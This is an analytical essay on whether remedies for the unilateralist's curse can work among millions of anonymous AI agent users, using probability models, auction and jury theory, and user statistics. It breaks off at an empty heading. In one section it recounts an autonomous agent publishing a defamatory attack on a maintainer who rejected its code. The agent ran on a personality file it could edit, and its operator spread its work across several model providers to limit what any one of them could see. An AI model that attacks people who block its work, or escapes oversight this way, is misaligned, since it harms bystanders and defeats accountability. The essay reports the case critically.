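# Remedies for the unilateralist's curse when the actors are millions of anonymous AI users

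## What is the unilateralist's curse, and what remedies were proposed?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a harmful project to go ahead when many well-meaning people could each start it alone. Everyone forms an opinion of the project, some opinions are too favourable, and the person with the most favourable opinion decides for everyone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a University of Oxford working paper. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) published the final version of the argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, with remedies ranging from discussing the project to obeying a vote.

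Most of their examples involve a handful of people or states, whereas AI agents have millions of users, most of whom do not know one another. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through software tools and accounts with little step-by-step direction, and each user decides what the agent may do without asking first. Whether the remedies can work among these users depends on what each remedy requires people to do, which in turn depends on how the curse works.

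### One actor is enough

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is a clear example. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, and that each decides separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree. None of the nations is greedy or malicious, but a nation's refusal binds only itself, so the nineteen refusals don't prevent the one nation from acting.

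This is a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can carry out an initiative (here, the spraying) regardless of what the others do. The definition also covers spoiling, in which any one member can block an initiative. For example, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support. In these cases, the curse leads to too few initiatives rather than too many.

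The introduction of rabbits to Australia has the least disputable outcome of the historical cases. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Victoria, did so, reportedly remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". By the late 1940s there were 600 million, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared DNA from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from the Australian mainland. Of those 62, 57 belonged to a single related group spread over thousands of kilometres, which the researchers traced to Austin's shipment of 24 animals.

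The same research complicates this example. Settlers had brought rabbits to Australia at least 90 times between 1788 and 1859, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* (2022), and none of those populations became invasive. The earlier animals were mostly domestic, while Austin's had wild ancestry. Many other colonists had therefore introduced rabbits too, rather than weighing the risk and holding back. The theory of the curse assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, but here the value seems to have depended on whose rabbits were released. Austin also wanted rabbits to shoot, rather than to serve the common good. The episode clearly shows that one person can determine the outcome for a continent, but it is weaker evidence that the harm came from one overly optimistic person in a group of careful judges.

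### The arithmetic

The second point is statistical and can be shown with a small model. An initiative has an unknown true value V*, its net contribution to the common good. Each of N actors has an estimate equal to V* plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a distribution F, where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. A naive actor goes ahead whenever their own estimate is above zero.

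Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is negative. A naive actor wrongly proceeds only if the error is larger than −V*, which is what it takes to lift the estimate above zero. One actor avoids this mistake with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N avoid it with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them wrongly proceeds is therefore

1 − F(−V*)^N.

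Bostrom and colleagues use errors that follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The size of a typical error thus becomes the unit for measuring harm. At V* = −1 a single naive actor proceeds 16% of the time. With four actors the chance that somebody proceeds is already about one half, and with five it is about 58%. Applying the formula to larger groups and worse initiatives gives these figures:

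| True value V* | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 1,000,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | practically 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | practically 100% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 2.7% | practically 100% |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 25% |

In the bottom row, the initiative has a value of −5, so any given actor has only about one chance in 3.5 million of mistaking it for a good one. Among a million naive actors, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is still about 25%. The working paper by Bostrom and colleagues includes a proof that this probability approaches 1 as N grows, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The one exception is when errors have an upper limit too small to make the initiative look good, in which case nobody acts.

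The million-actor column may still be unreliable, because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve, and there is no particular reason to think that human misjudgment follows the curve that far out. The 25% figure is too low if gross errors are more common than the curve implies, and too high if the million people get their information from the same sources, because correlated errors produce fewer outliers. In the extreme case, a million people who all copied one estimate would pose the same risk as a single actor.

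The result holds even when individual estimates are unbiased. People in the model are as likely to underestimate an initiative's value as to overestimate it, and the asymmetry arises only because one yes outweighs any number of noes. With five actors and a good initiative (V* = +1), the group misses out only if all five wrongly decline, which happens about once in 10,000 times. With an equally bad initiative (V* = −1), one wrong yes is enough, and the group goes wrong more than half the time. A general bias towards optimism would worsen the curse. A bias towards pessimism can offset it up to a point, but the chance of a mistaken launch still grows with N. The curse also applies, in a milder form, to initiatives that can be undone. People then waste resources undoing mistakes, or supporters and opponents keep reversing each other's actions.

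Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group judgment. If people are right more often than not, and their errors are unrelated, their average estimate gets closer to the truth as the group grows. But their highest estimate drifts further above the truth, so a larger group is more dangerous when the person with that estimate can act alone.

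### The winner's curse

Economists knew this pattern from auctions before anyone applied it to the common good. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land, and the oil under it is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, and it then finds less oil than it expected. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the other participants may include everyone in the world with an interest in the item, and that they all thought it worth less than the winner paid.

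A careful bidder can allow for this in advance. A bid matters only if it wins (Thaler and Imas, *The Winner's Curse*, 2025), and winning is bad news about the amount of oil, so the bidder should ask what the tract is worth given that everyone else bid less. The economist Robert Wilson worked out the best strategy for such auctions in the 1960s and 1970s. He showed that bidders will bid below their own best estimate, which economists call shading, and will shade more when the uncertainty is greater (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The quest for the perfect auction*, 2020).

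The same reasoning applies to someone who could start an initiative. Their choice matters only if nobody else would start it, in which case everyone else has considered the initiative and declined. Those refusals are evidence against it, and the person should take them into account. Just as a bidder should bid less, someone considering an initiative should require a higher estimate of its value before acting.

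People are bad at this in auctions. Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders usually made money, about 65% of what theory predicted for rational players. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, where theory predicted a profit of $4.68. These bidders became more aggressive as the group grew, whereas rational bidders would become more cautious. Experience in the trade did not help either, as managers of construction firms did no better than the students when a related study put them through a similar auction. Thaler and Imas report that the central findings have held up through decades of later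 research, and in WMOT's *How to avoid 'The Winner's Curse'* (2025), Thaler still advises bidding more cautiously the more bidders there are.

The parallel with auctions is imperfect. A bidder with more rivals has to bid higher to win but lower to avoid overpaying. Someone who cares only about the common good has no wish to be the one who acts, so a larger group only gives them a reason for caution. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how badly well-meaning people would handle the curse, though they do suggest that few people will think of the correction unprompted.

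### The remedies

Bostrom and two colleagues propose a principle of conformity: someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less ready to act alone, by enough to lift the curse. Lifting the curse means removing the excess initiatives it causes, assuming everyone in the situation follows the remedy, an assumption that is easy to overlook when there are five actors. The principle doesn't specify how to become less ready, and the three philosophers describe several ways without ranking them. They also concede that many people in history have acted alone with good results.

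The obvious first remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope that this resolves their disagreement.

If the actors still disagree, or cannot talk to each other, each can adjust their own judgment. An actor who learns what the others think can treat their disagreement as a sign of possible error and move towards their view. One who cannot learn this can still lower their own estimate of the action's value, and should lower it more when there are more actors.

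The remaining remedies belong to what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference. Everyone keeps their own opinion of the initiative but lets something else decide whether they act on it. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", and several norms fit it:

- The tallest-decides rule gives the decision to the tallest person able to undertake the initiative and tells all the others to abstain. It shows that even an arbitrary rule can lift the curse, and its inventors do not expect anyone to adopt it.
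- The existing-institutions norm tells actors to defer to laws or customs that already restrain lone action, provided that general deference to them would lift the curse.
- The majority-vote norm tells actors to promote a vote among those able to act, to obey the result and to encourage others to obey it.
- The imagined-vote norm tells an actor to go ahead only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would approve.
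- A moratorium halts the activity for a period or until conditions are met, as American microbiologists did with one kind of genetic research in 1974, so that the group has time to settle on rules.

These remedies can make harmful launches much less likely. If five naive actors can each launch an initiative with a value of −1, at least one of them does so 58% of the time. The tallest-decides rule lowers this to 16%, because only one estimate counts and it wasn't selected for its optimism. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake.

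### Small, known and like-minded?

These remedies read like advice for a committee. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, has an entry on the curse edited by Schubert (2022). It describes the remedies as steps that "members of a group" might take: set up a decision procedure, deliberate, or create a norm of deferring to one another. One could easily conclude from this that the remedies need a small, known and like-minded group.

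Each part of that claim has some support. Discussion takes more time and resources with every person who joins, and the published calculations comparing the remedies assume five actors. Holding a vote requires knowing who is entitled to vote. People who want different things have little reason to defer to each other. "Like-minded" here has to mean sharing aims but not estimates, because actors who shared both would all act or all abstain, and no lone optimist could act against the judgment of the rest.

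Bostrom and colleagues state that some of their proposals, but not all, require actors to be able to identify the other parties. When discussing information sharing, they note that participants may be unable to identify one another. In the 2013 version, they wrote more bluntly that participants "may not even know of each other's existence". Anonymity was thus part of the problem from the start, and it is one of the reasons they looked for remedies beyond discussion.

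They are less clear about which remedies survive it. They group the existing-institutions norm with the majority-vote norm, as norms that lift the curse only where a high degree of communication and coordination is possible, and they offer the imagined-vote norm for cases without either. This classification is convincing for voting but puzzling for institutions, since a person can obey a law without any idea of who else is subject to it. Perhaps they mean the coordination needed to build an institution and keep people loyal to it. They also count the tallest-decides rule among the methods that work without communication, although nobody can follow it without knowing whether someone taller is in the group. Five people in a room can see who is tallest, but strangers who never meet cannot. A remedy that needs no communication may therefore still require a good deal of knowledge about the others.

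Two further requirements are unrelated to names. First, according to Bostrom and colleagues, most of the remedies work only if the actors recognise that they are in a unilateralist situation. A scientist who knows that four other laboratories have the same dangerous result will almost certainly recognise this, but someone alone with a decision that looks private may never ask who else is making it. Second, shading typically requires the actor to know or estimate how many others there are. A rough figure may be enough, but the table above shows the effect of a badly wrong one. An initiative with a value of −3 has a 2.7% chance of going ahead among twenty naive actors and is nearly certain to go ahead among a million. The working paper allows for uncertainty about the number, but this makes the calculation much more complicated.

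Shared aims are the hardest of the three properties to do without, because the principle of conformity applies only to people acting for the common good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss self-interested actors in a footnote. Such people can go wrong by overestimating their own gain, which resembles the curse, or because what is good for them is bad for everyone else. Shading can help with the overestimate but not with the conflict of interest, since a person who would profit from a harmful initiative can estimate its value to themselves correctly and still go ahead.

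## How do users of AI agents differ from the group the remedies were written for?

The working assumption here is that some uses of an AI agent can harm many people, and that one careless user is enough to cause that harm. Without this assumption, the unilateralist's curse has little bearing on AI agents. Plenty of everyday use does not meet it. For example, if an agent orders the wrong shoes, its owner pays for them. The assumption is more plausible when an agent can reach things that strangers depend on. An agent might submit faulty code to a free software library that thousands of other programs use, or an attacker might take over the agent's computer and use it to attack other people. In such cases, the initiative is a choice about granted autonomy, meaning what the user lets the agent do without asking first.

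Even these cases fit the theory imperfectly. In the basic model of Bostrom and colleagues, it matters only whether at least one actor goes ahead, as when somebody publishes a secret. With agents, a thousand users who grant the same permission may do a thousand times as much damage as one. The risk also varies between users, since someone whose agent can only read a calendar exposes other people to much less than someone whose agent can publish articles. The number of users is therefore an upper limit on the number of actors in any one unilateralist situation, and the actual number is often much lower.

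### Counting the users

Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, send emails and book travel, has far more users than the five or twenty actors in the original examples. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A quarter of Muse's adopters use it every day, according to the company's October call with analysts (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

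The number of active users is smaller. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data from the weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Which figure to use is unclear, because someone who has stopped opening the app makes no new decisions about it but may have left old permissions in place. The choice affects the estimated risk. If an initiative has a value of −5, on the scale where a typical error of judgment is 1, the chance that at least one naive actor goes ahead is about 58% among 3 million people and 94% among 10 million, provided errors that large still follow the bell curve.

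It is harder to count agents that people run on their own computers. The best known is OpenClaw, a free program that works through its owner's files, email and online accounts. By May 2026 its page on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, had more than 360,000 stars, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). That made it the sixth most-starred project there, but stars are bookmarks and don't show how many people run the program.

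Another way to count users is to look for running copies of the software. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposal for classifying agents, cites checks from late March that found about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet. More than 15,000 of them had known flaws that could let an outsider run commands on the machine. OpenClaw was designed to run on the owner's device without being reachable from the internet, so the checks tend to find people who exposed it, by mistake or on purpose, and miss those who set it up as intended.

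The highest figure comes from OpenClaw itself. When the project became a non-profit foundation in mid-2026, it announced 4.5 million "new claws" a week, without explaining what counts as one. At that rate there would be 234 million after a year, so many of them are presumably short-lived or belong to people who start several. There are signs of a slowdown. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that work on OpenClaw's core code was falling from its spring peak by the end of the study, as was the creation of new skills (downloadable instructions for particular tasks) in its public registry. But a program can gain users while fewer people work on it or write skills for it.

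Nobody has a full count of agent users. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only 17,000 human owners in its database, or about 88 agents for each owner (Wiz, *Hacking Moltbook*). The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a short program could have signed up millions more agents. People could also post while posing as agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to tell the difference (Fortune, 2026). Wiz could count the owners only because the site had exposed a key to its whole database. Outsiders normally can't make this check, and a person who uses several services will appear in several companies' totals.

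Whether to count owners or agents depends on where the mistake comes from. If the danger is that somebody overestimates how much freedom an agent can safely have, the actors are the 17,000 owners, because a person with 88 agents still has only one opinion. For an initiative with a value of −5, the chance that at least one naive actor goes ahead is about 0.5% if the actors are the 17,000 owners and 35% if they are the 1.5 million agents. But an agent may also do something its owner neither wanted nor expected, and each additional agent adds to that risk even if every owner judged sensibly. The number of owners is the better figure for the unilateralist's curse, because the curse concerns errors of judgment.

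### An operator nobody could name

Laboratories or governments that could each start the same project can often find one another. One reason Bostrom and colleagues give for limiting a vote to those able to act is that this group would in many cases be fairly easy to identify. With AI agents, it can be hard to identify even one of the people involved.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor change that might make the library faster. Willison (2026) considered the proposal clearly AI-generated. It answered a request that the maintainers had labelled as a good first task. PC Gamer reports that Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to its blog,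 where it had published an attack of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh compiled the account's GitHub activity using a method Robert Lehmann had sent him. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that an agent was running by itself at the time. But he could not tell from public records who had set up the agent or whether that person had asked for the attack. He publicly asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

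The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific programs, submit the fixes and blog about its work. Otherwise, by their own account, they gave it "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

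A file describing the agent's personality may have contributed. It contained instructions not to stand down if the agent was right, and to push back against humans who tried to intimidate it. The agent was free to edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

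He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person was pretending to be one. These are one victim's estimates, but he gives the evidence on each side. The agent's posts appeared too quickly for a person to have written them, and it later published an apology, which a troll would have had little reason to do. But the operator could have sent it instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and nobody can verify the operator's account. On the possibility of a human impostor, he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

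The operator's identity is still not public, partly because Shambaugh kept the clues he found about the person's location and background to himself. He did not want to start a witch hunt. The operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), so better evidence about who wrote the attack may be lost for good. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. An OpenClaw agent needs an access key for each commercial model it uses, so those companies probably had some record of the customer. An investigator with legal powers might have been able to combine those records, although an open-weight model on the operator's own computer would have left no such record.

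A second incident arose from the first when the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never given. Shambaugh established that an AI tool had made them up, and the site admitted it. The site apologised, its reporter took responsibility, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the statement. Shambaugh regards this as reputation working properly, because everyone knew whom to blame and the publication had a good name to protect. The agent's operator, by contrast, had no public name to lose. This pressure matters for any remedy that depends on a norm, and peers cannot apply it to someone they cannot identify.

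Muse users, by contrast, have accounts with Meta, and those who shop through the agent pay through Stripe, a payment company. Meta therefore knows quite a lot about them, although they remain strangers to each other. "Anonymous" can thus mean unknown to other users, as agent users normally are, or unknown to everybody, which takes some effort. The first kind of anonymity is enough to prevent users from consulting one another before they act.

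### Convenience and profit

The principle of conformity applies only to people acting for the common good, and the model behind it assumes that this is every actor's only aim. Bidders in an auction, by contrast, each want to buy something that is valuable to them personally.

People with personal agents often resemble the bidders. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* attributes the rapid adoption of OpenClaw to convenience and low setup cost, and the OpenClaw project promises its users "Your agent, your machine, your rules". People most often use Muse for shopping, and their average purchase is more than $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it also has a reason to want users to let the agent buy things.

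Self-interest changes the problem because an accurate estimate can then lead to the wrong act. Suppose that granting an agent some permission brings its user a benefit b and costs everyone else h. The value of the initiative to the common good is

V* = b − h.

Someone acting for the common good goes ahead with an action if they estimate that its benefit to them exceeds its harm to others, while a selfish user goes ahead if it benefits them at all. The selfish user therefore does net harm, without misjudging the facts, whenever an action benefits them by less than it harms others.

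A user who lets an agent answer emails without being asked might save $10 worth of time a week, while other people lose $30 worth sorting out its errors, for a net harm of $20. A selfish user who knows both figures exactly will still let the agent do this. So will a moderately considerate user who gives other people's losses a quarter of the weight of their own, because $10 is more than a quarter of $30.

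Here the typical user goes ahead, not just the most optimistic one, and if 10 million do so, the net harm is $200 million a week. Sharing information and shading estimates don't help, because the users already have the right figures. Even a vote may fail. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favour, while almost all of the millions affected are against. They leave open who should get a vote, but if the electorate consists of users who gain from a permission at other people's expense, one would expect a majority to vote for the harmful choice.

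These problems are less serious when users bear much of the harm themselves. *ASTELD* cites more than 30,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw with material security risks. An agent that holds its owner's passwords and files endangers the owner first, so many of these owners had probably misjudged the risk, and a better estimate would have made even entirely selfish ones more careful. To that extent, a selfish user has reason to be as careful as an altruistic one, and advice about overestimating the benefits is useful to both.

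Motives can also be mixed. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed the public-spirited aim of helping scientific software, and ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. These precautions protected the operator's personal data but did nothing for Shambaugh. He suspects that when the attack went viral, the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. If he is right, the operator didn't set out to do harm but wasn't carefully serving the common good either, and a request to defer to others for the common good might have had some effect, though perhaps not much.

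### People who want the harm

A few people in any large population want to cause harm for its own sake. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) asks what would happen if some new technology made mass destruction easy. In one of its thought experiments, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it, but some would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, and Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". Unlike the optimist in the unilateralist's curse, such a person need not have misjudged anything. Asking them to reconsider whether the project serves the common good is pointless, because they already know that it does not.

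A larger group is more likely to include someone willing to use an agent destructively. If one person in a million is willing, a group of twenty has a one in 50,000 chance of including such a person. Among 10 million users there would be about ten, and the chance of there being none is less than one in 20,000. Persuading half of these people to change their minds would help very little, because about five would remain and the chance of there being none would still be under 1%.

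Bostrom considers four responses: restricting the development of dangerous technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited potential as general solutions. Preventive policing would have to stop individuals before they act, which he thinks could require surveillance of almost everyone. His example is a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck that continuously sends video and audio to computers for analysis, with human officers called in when something looks suspicious. Global governance would also be needed, because a state that failed to police its own population could endanger the others, and states can themselves be the source of the danger. Bostrom acknowledges that a tyranny could use such powers. He thinks they might be worth having despite serious drawbacks if the vulnerable world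 hypothesis is true, but he does not recommend that governments simply adopt them.

Unlike the remedies for the unilateralist's curse, these responses would work on unwilling people. Global governance also has a role in another of his scenarios, closer to the emails above, in which a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect is devastating. None of them needs to be malicious, and rules backed by penalties could change their incentives.

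Bostrom's argument only partly applies to AI agents. People who would use one to harass or defraud others are probably much more common than people who would destroy civilization. Shambaugh argues that agents have already made personal harassment easy to carry out and hard to trace, whether or not an operator intends it. But the case for watching everybody is that civilization's survival is at stake, and a defamatory blog post does far too little harm to justify it. How much surveillance is justified depends on how much damage one person can do with an agent.

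Malicious users can also make everyone else's restraint useless. This happens when a single act does all the damage, as with publishing a dangerous secret, and at least one person is determined to do it. If the damage instead grows with the number of people who act, each well-meaning user who holds back still prevents some of it.

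## Can each user correct for the curse alone?

In principle, each user can correct for the curse alone by shading, which means demanding a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. Shading requires no vote, no discussion and no knowledge of who the other users are, so it is the strongest counterexample to the claim that every remedy needs a small, known and like-minded group. Users still have to care about the common good and know roughly how many others could take the same step, though how precisely they need to know this depends on their evidence. A million strangers who shade correctly do better than four with one kind of evidence, but with another kind they carry out a harmful initiative 42% of the time, even though all of them are altruistic and perfectly rational.

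### Acting as if nobody else would

A choice about an initiative, like a bid in an auction, matters only if it is decisive, meaning that nobody else would act. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a rational person would therefore estimate the initiative's value assuming that their choice is decisive, without needing to know whether it is.

Suppose a thousand users each have an agent that has found the same flaw in a widely used program, and each must decide whether to let the agent publish it. Publishing might get the flaw repaired sooner, or it might help criminals. A user who thinks it would do slightly more good than harm should imagine that the other 999 have kept quiet. If those users follow their own opinions, their silence means that all 999 decided publishing would do more harm. A slightly favourable opinion can't outweigh 999 unfavourable ones, though a very favourable one might.

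The argument works only when one act does all the damage, as in this case. When each user who grants a permission adds to the damage, as with careless emails, each choice matters whatever the others do, so users have no reason to be more cautious when there are more of them.

### How high to set the bar

Bostrom and colleagues worked out the best threshold for a simple case. As in the basic model, errors follow the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The true values of initiatives follow the same curve, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. All the actors know this and use the same threshold T. The best T is 0 for a single actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

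A short argument extends these results to larger groups. Consider someone whose estimate is exactly T. If this person is decisive, every other estimate is lower, so theirs contains the largest of the N errors. Call that error M. The initiative is then really worth T − M. At the best threshold the person should be indifferent between acting and not acting, which means that T − M should average zero. So T should be roughly the average size of the largest error among N people. (The exact condition gives less weight to values of T − M that are rare among initiatives, and this lowers T a little.)

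The largest error in a group averages 0.56 for two people and 1.03 for four, close to the published thresholds. It averages about 3.2 for a thousand people and 4.9 for a million. The table shows the results when everyone uses the best threshold for their group's size.

| Actors | Best threshold | Chance that a harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good initiative (V* = +1) goes ahead |
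|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1% | practically 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.2% | practically 100% |

A larger group is more dangerous if its members are naive, but safer if they shade correctly. Good initiatives still go ahead because a million people include a few with extremely favourable estimates. If an initiative is worth +1, about 60 of the million will have an estimate above the threshold, and one is enough for it to go ahead. If it is worth −1, usually nobody will.

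The threshold also rises very slowly with the number of actors, from 4.4 for 100,000 people to 4.9 for a million and 5.3 for ten million. If a million users all believe that there are 100,000 of them, the chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead rises from 0.2% to about 4%, which is still far below the near-certainty of a launch among naive actors. Overestimating the number of users by a factor of ten does almost no harm, because at least one of them will still launch the good initiative.

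The outcome now depends on a few people with extreme opinions, and on those opinions being good evidence. In this model an estimate of 4.9 is much more likely to come from a good initiative than from a bad one, but in practice it may come from someone who has misread the instructions. If one user in 10,000 is extremely enthusiastic for reasons unrelated to the initiative's merits, a million users include 100 such people. They outnumber the 60 whose enthusiasm the evidence supports, and they will go ahead whether the initiative is good or bad.

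### When opinions are only favourable or unfavourable

A user is more likely to think that letting an agent do something is a good or bad idea than to have an estimate to one decimal place. The mathematics of such yes-or-no impressions comes from research on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict, where any one juror can secure an acquittal, just as any one actor can launch an initiative. It finds that when jurors take into account that their vote matters only if it is decisive, unanimity can produce high rates of both false convictions and false acquittals. Many other rules, including a simple majority, do much better.

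*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, applies this theory to the unilateralist's curse. In its example, a group of scientists has accidentally made a dangerous virus, and any one of them could publish the discovery. Suppose that publication is as likely to be good as bad, that each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time, and that wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly keeping silent.

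A scientist with a favourable impression might reason that her choice is decisive only if all the others have kept silent, in which case their impressions must be unfavourable and she should keep silent too. But if the others reason in the same way, they will keep silent whatever their impressions. She then learns nothing from their silence, and should trust her own impression and publish. If the others have also reasoned this far, their silence is informative again and the argument repeats. Neither "always publish if the impression is favourable" nor "never publish" is therefore a stable rule for the group.

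Under the stable rule that treats everybody alike, people with unfavourable impressions never act, and people with favourable ones act with some small probability a. Let s = N × a. If the initiative is good, about 75% of people have favourable impressions, so an average of 0.75s people act. In a large group, the chance that nobody acts is then e^(−0.75s). If the initiative is harmful, an average of 0.25s people act, and the chance that nobody acts is e^(−0.25s).

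A favourable impression is three times as likely when the initiative is good. Someone with such an impression is therefore indifferent between acting and not acting when

3 × e^(−0.75s) = e^(−0.25s),

which gives s = 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. The chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead is 1 − e^(−0.25s), about 42%. The chance that a good one doesn't is e^(−0.75s), about 19%.

For a million people, a is about 2.2 in a million, so someone who thinks the initiative is a good idea should hold a private lottery with about a 1 in 455,000 chance of winning, and act only if they win. It is hard to imagine anyone using such a lottery to decide what their agent may do.

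Group size hardly affects these error rates. With 15 people, each person with a favourable impression should act about 15% of the time, and the group then launches a harmful initiative 43% of the time and misses a good one 18% of the time. As the post says, rational actors avoid the near-certain disaster of a large naive group, but they still do badly. Averaged over good and harmful initiatives, the million are wrong 31% of the time, while any one of them deciding for everybody would be wrong 25% of the time. If 15 people voted and obeyed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

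Misjudging the number of users also does far more harm than in the bell-curve model. If the million users believe there are only 100,000 of them, each acts ten times too often, and a harmful initiative has a 99.6% chance of going ahead. If they believe there are ten million, they miss 85% of good initiatives.

Rational actors are more careful when a mistaken launch would do more harm. If it is twice as bad as a missed opportunity, the chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead falls to 18%, but the group misses 54% of the good ones. Once it is three times as bad, nobody should act, because even a lone decision-maker with a favourable impression would at best be indifferent. For an initiative that could be catastrophic, shading therefore becomes abstention, which has the practical advantage that nobody needs to know how many other actors there are.

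### How strong can the case for going ahead be?

Shading works almost perfectly for a million people in the bell-curve model and poorly in the yes-or-no model. The difference comes from how strong a single person's evidence can be. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) lets jurors' impressions range from faint suspicion to near-certainty. As the jury grows, the chance of a wrong verdict goes to zero under every voting rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity. Under unanimity, it stays above zero if no juror can be arbitrarily sure of guilt or innocence. The paper's 1999 revision adds that without such a limit, the chance of a wrong verdict may go to zero even under unanimity.

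In the bell-curve model, there is no limit to how strong one person's evidence can be. An estimate of 4.9 is strong evidence that an initiative is good, an estimate of 6 is stronger still, and somebody in a large enough group will have an estimate that high. In the yes-or-no model, the best evidence anyone can have is a favourable impression that is right three times out of four. If impressions were right 90% of the time, a very large group would launch a harmful initiative 24% of the time and miss a good one 8% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the figures would be about 5% and 1%.

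*Convergence results for unanimous voting* gives a condition under which unanimous juries reach the right verdict as they grow, and notes that it is equivalent to one Paul Milgrom had found for auctions. In both cases one participant decides the outcome, so the result can be reliable only if that participant's evidence can be overwhelming.

Only the evidence for acting has to be overwhelming. Evidence against acting doesn't help in the same way, however strong it is, because the person who has it can only abstain. In one of Duggan and Martinelli's examples, jurors can become arbitrarily sure that a defendant is guilty, but their evidence of innocence has a maximum strength. One juror is enough to acquit, so acquittal corresponds to launching the initiative. If the strongest evidence of innocence is three times as likely to come from an innocent defendant as from a guilty one, and the two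 errors matter equally, Duggan and Martinelli's formulas give the same figures as before: the jury acquits 42% of the guilty and convicts 19% of the innocent, whatever its size.

Users of AI agents seem to be in a similar position. One serious accident can show that a permission is dangerous, but a long run without accidents is weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a dangerous permission harms a stranger once in every thousand months of use. A user who grants it for a year will see no accident 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for a harmless permission, so the user learns very little from a year without accidents. A security engineer who has analyzed the software may know much more, but most users have only their own experience and whatever they have read.

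### Guessing the number of users

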